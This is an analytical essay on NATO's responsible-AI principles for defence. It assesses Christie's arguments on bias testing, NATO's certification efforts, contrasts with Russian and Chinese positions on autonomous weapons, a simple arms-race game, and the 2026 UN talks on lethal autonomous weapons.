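In the 2020 article, Christie mentions bias mitigation only in a list of what data policy should cover, alongside data cleaning as part of quality control. This treats bias as a technical defect that, like a wrong label, makes a system perform worse. The approach is practical because even an engineer who would ignore an ethical guideline wants software that works in every season and for every user.

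NATO's commitment goes further, covering the use of a system as well as its data, and the strategy specifically mentions bias related to gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. McDermid, in *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 opinion piece for the NATO Association of Canada, gives military examples. Recruitment software may pass over women because few served in the past, a voice system may fail to recognise a servicewoman, and targeting software may mistake civilian men for combatants. Bias can also enter when programmers choose an indirect measure for something they cannot observe. If they use "adult male near a vehicle" as a sign of a combatant, even perfectly accurate data will not correct the mistake, so data quality control is only part of the remedy.

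Christie and co-authors wrote in 2023 that bias mitigation requires explainability, both to identify the affected groups and to know that bias caused a decision. This claim is too strong, because testers can find bias without knowing how a system works internally. For example, they can play a voice system 1,000 recordings of men and 1,000 of women, and they have found a bias if the error rate is 2 per cent for men and 8 per cent for women. To examine a single decision, they can change one feature, such as the pitch of the voice, and see whether the result changes. Explanations are more useful for finding out why the error rates differ, or for noticing a group that nobody thought to measure.

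Error rates are harder to measure reliably for small groups. If a test set contains 950 men and only 50 women, the system could make no errors with the women and still have a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent for them, by the same calculation as for the drone. Testers must also check that error rates are low as well as similar across groups, because targeting software that mistakes more civilian men than women for combatants could reach equal rates by making more mistakes about women.

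Group testing could also help with Christie's suggestion in the 2021 chapter that allies might exchange trained models where privacy laws prevent them from sharing data. Christie acknowledged that full access to the data makes consistent cleaning and documentation easier. A country that receives only the model cannot inspect the original data for gaps, but it can measure the model's errors on its own people and terrain.

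### What NATO has built since 2021

NATO gave its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board much of the work of turning principles into tests. The board's functions, which NATO published in October 2022, included writing a certification standard for responsible AI. This "process standard" was to resemble the methodological standards that Christie and the co-authors favoured. Leaders of NATO's own AI projects were to assess periodically whether they followed the principles. National governments, which own most of the alliance's weapons, could choose whether to use the board's tools. The board also had to avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

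These arrangements are fairly weak for a weapon. A project leader who wants to deliver on time has a reason to grade the project generously, and the governments with the most dangerous systems can ignore the standard. Self-assessment may be enough for office software at headquarters.

Work on the standard began in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO planned an alliance-wide system for TEVV that would use test centres affiliated with its Defence Innovation Accelerator, an agency that helps companies develop military technology. NATO also conceded, three years after promising lifelong testing, that it needed a better understanding of how many skilled testers, laboratories and certification bodies were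 available.

In 2026 McDermid wrote that the certification framework was still under development and that NATO had no overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation. A paper that year from NATO's Science and Technology Organization proposed a way to assess systems against the six principles, but McDermid noted remaining gaps in measurement, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate.

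NATO leaders endorsed a plan in 2025 under which members aim to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months and to "accept risk" in doing so, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, last updated on 30 November 2026. The plan includes NATO standards of approval, which could give testers a firm role in the process if those standards cover reliability in detail. The page still describes the Review Board as the focal point for responsible AI.

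European governments may have to do more of the testing themselves. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says they had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. It describes American policy as now putting speed first and setting aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. If governments can no longer rely on the seller's tests, they need their own test ranges and staff, and enough access to the weapons to test them.

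## How Christie contrasts NATO with Russia and China

Christie contrasts NATO's members with their rivals in two ways. His 2022 article in European View compares who is ahead in military AI, and his 2023 article with Ertan, Adomaitis and Klaus compares what each government has promised not to do. These contrasts rest on different evidence and favor conflicting policies, because a government that fears falling behind wants to move faster, and some safeguards take time. Readers can easily merge the two, since anyone who sees China as a dangerous competitor may also assume that it is careless.

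### The competition for military AI

In the 2022 article, Christie wrote that China "poses the greatest challenge to Western nations" in military AI, citing work by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military. Christie wrote that Russia was also pursuing these capabilities, partly through espionage, and pointed to cases in the Netherlands and France. Christie also described defences that Western governments had already strengthened, such as export controls and foreign investment screening.

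Most of the article's figures compare the allies with each other. In 2020 private investment in AI was about $23.6 billion in the United States and $2 billion in the European Union. The US government spent roughly €90 billion on defence research, development and testing in the 2021 fiscal year, while the EU spent €8 billion in 2020, though Christie warned that the two sums are not fully comparable. China appears only in a comparison of scientific output. In 2019 it produced 22.4 per cent of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications, ahead of the EU with 16.4 per cent and the United States with 14.6 per cent. The article gives no figures for Russia.

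These numbers are now out of date, and even in 2022 they supported Christie's case for European investment better than the claim about China. Publication counts do not measure what an army can deploy. Christie also does not claim that China or Russia is less careful with AI than NATO is.

### What Christie and the co-authors wrote about restraint

So far as Christie makes that claim at all, it comes from the 2023 article's survey of national positions. The co-authors cited commentators who considered China's definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) unclear and thought it might permit weapons that nobody can switch off or that do not distinguish between targets. They also wrote that a Chinese position paper from early 2022 acknowledged the risks of military AI but contained no specific commitment pointing towards national rules on LAWS.

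China's own papers suggest that the problem with the definition is instead that it is too narrow. In 2018 China told the UN expert group that LAWS have five features: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban based on this definition would cover a machine that nobody can deactivate but miss a weapon that chooses its own targets and has an off switch. Since no sensible commander wants a weapon without an off switch, China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing.

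The 2022 position paper is also more substantial than the co-authors' summary implies. China called on states in it to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can stop them at any time, which is close to NATO's principle of governability. It also urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. In another paper that July, which the co-authors did not discuss, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, those with the five features, from "acceptable" ones that people control and can suspend. But the co-authors were right that China addressed its advice to all countries and did not specify what its own forces must do.

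They wrote that Russia considers existing international humanitarian law (IHL) sufficient and has consistently opposed a binding treaty on LAWS. Russia instead proposed that all states follow Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a government to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The co-authors also attributed to Russia the view that "excessive regulation can hamper the pace of development" of AI, quoting a 2021 commentary by Dominik Jankowski rather than a Russian document.

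Russia's submissions to the UN talks confirm that it opposes a treaty, but Russia accepted that people must control such weapons and argued that each state should decide how. The methods it listed include the ability to deactivate the weapon and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Western specialists recommend much the same limits for cases where live supervision is impossible. Russia also replied to its critics that more accurate automated weapons could reduce accidental harm to civilians. Christie and the co-authors used a similar accuracy argument to defend black boxes.

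The survey compares what governments have declared, and these declarations differ less than Christie's contrast suggests. NATO's six principles are more detailed than the Chinese and Russian papers, and NATO has set up a board to apply them, but they are political commitments and not legally binding. To compare how countries act, an outsider would need each country's legal reviews of new weapons, test records and investigations of mistaken attacks. Governments keep most of these secret.

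### Differences among the allies

NATO's members did not share a single position on LAWS either. In March 2022 the United States submitted a paper to the UN talks with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Ten other participants, among them Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted their own. As the co-authors pointed out, both groups proposed to prohibit the same four types of LAWS:

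- weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason
- weapons designed to attack or terrorise civilians
- weapons designed to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive in relation to the military advantage
- weapons with autonomous functions designed for attacks that would not be the responsibility of the human command using them

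The co-authors saw this overlap as the best chance so far of an agreed prohibition. They acknowledged that all four bans arguably follow from IHL and from the guiding principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. A government that already obeys the law would therefore give up very little by accepting them. This helps to explain why such different countries could agree. The bans would still clarify the law, making it harder for a government that broke one to claim it was unsure what the law required.

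The two groups differed on the form of the rules. The ten wanted a new protocol, binding on the states that joined it, while the American group offered "principles and good practices". The co-authors noted that the American group's paper would allow a weapon that attacks military targets lawfully without a person in the loop. Senior American officials had said that the United States had no fully autonomous weapons but might develop them if its competitors did.

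The United Kingdom signed the American paper, yet in June 2022 it repeated that it had "no intention of developing" fully autonomous weapons. France had rejected such weapons since 2013. In 2021 its defence ethics committee accepted partially autonomous weapons under five conditions: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Both countries' positions rule out only "fully" autonomous weapons, so both can still automate a great deal.

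### The race argument

In a 2021 chapter in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues, Christie had already offered an explanation for why leading powers resist limits. Christie started from the assumption that states expect AI to become able to handle most tactical military activities without people. Each major power then fears that its rivals will soon make tactical decisions much faster, so it removes some of the human constraints within its own forces, and all of them end up with extensive autonomy. Christie inferred that leading powers would resist international limits while states with less chance of building such weapons would call for them, found this pattern in the UN talks, and concluded that governments had adopted something like the starting assumption.

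The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because other motives would produce the same pattern. A state that cannot build autonomous weapons loses nothing if everyone bans them, and it may fear becoming their target. A major power may reject a treaty because it cannot check whether its rivals are complying. The 2023 article gives a similar but broader explanation, that rival powers distrust each other and want to keep their options open. It adds that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than other weapons and less dangerous to the side using them, advantages that the banned chemical and biological weapons lack.

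A simple game shows when the race would occur. Suppose two rivals each decide whether a person must approve every shot. If both require approval, each scores 3. If only one drops the requirement, it acts faster and scores 4, while the other scores 1. If both drop it, each scores 2. Each country gains one point by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, so both drop it and score 2 instead of 3.

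Unreliable weapons change the result. Suppose that a country without the approval step also loses *c* points because its weapons hit its own troops or waste ammunition on decoys. Dropping the step now raises its score only if *c* is less than 1. If *c* is 2, a country that keeps the step scores 3 instead of 2 against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a reckless one. Christie expects that commanders will not entrust certain tasks to machines, which amounts to saying that *c* is still high for those tasks. It will fall as the machines improve. Governments may also start the race too early, because they act on what they expect of future weapons and of each other.

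Christie and the co-authors conceded in 2023 that a state which takes IHL seriously could be at a military disadvantage against an opponent with little regard for it, and that states with stricter rules on LAWS accept them "to their relative strategic detriment". Many safeguards, such as careful testing, also help the state that adopts them, because an unreliable weapon is a liability to its owner. But this doesn't resolve the case that worried the co-authors, because the cost *c* includes only harm that the armed force itself suffers. A weapon that reliably destroys its targets and kills many civilians nearby may do very little harm to a ruthless government that uses it. Against such an opponent, the case for restraint has to rest on law and morality, or on the political damage that civilian deaths cause.

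### The UN talks in 2026

The race argument implies that the United States will side with Russia against binding limits, as it did in 2026. In 2023 the convention's members mandated the UN expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement but left its legal status open, and the group's chair began presenting drafts in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

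Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries proposed in October to hold 25 days of negotiations on a binding protocol in 2027. One of them, Belgium, is a NATO member. The decision fell to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

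*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Supporters of a treaty first replaced the proposed protocol with an "instrument" that might mix binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three the text committed states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

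Other accounts report the same result but judge it differently. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened agreement to continue talks until 2028 without a commitment to binding rules, and reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The mandate allows a binding agreement, but Russia and the United States can each veto one.

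In Geneva, the United States was on Russia's side on the question of a treaty, though by Løvold's account it was Russia that refused the last compromise. The division was therefore not between NATO and its rivals. Neither Løvold nor ABC News names China among the countries that weakened the text, but this is poor evidence of Chinese support, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it.

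### Political promises and battlefield use

NATO allies have also split over voluntary commitments. At the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and called for testing and risk assessment. Several NATO members signed, but neither the United States nor China did, although both had endorsed a more modest text at the first summit in 2023.

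After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke on 20 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a binding mandate. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. "Involved" could describe an operator who approves each shot or an officer who chose the search area hours earlier, so both armed forces could probably keep their present plans.

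There is little battlefield evidence. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself, though Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the claim. Ukraine, which NATO members arm, uses drones that complete an attack after jamming cuts the operator's link, though a person usually chooses the target first. Both sides have the same reason to automate, since a drone that needs a radio link is useless when the enemy jams it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable record of its conduct.

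Christie's contrast on competition has held up better than his contrast on restraint. The United States and China are still rivals in AI, even as they make joint statements about it. Unlike China and Russia, the United States has a detailed public directive on autonomous weapons, which critics can use to hold it to account. But President Trump has ordered a revision of that directive, and speed is now the first priority of American policy. The contrast on restraint fits Belgium, which proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, much better than it fits the United States, whose five principles were the model for NATO's.
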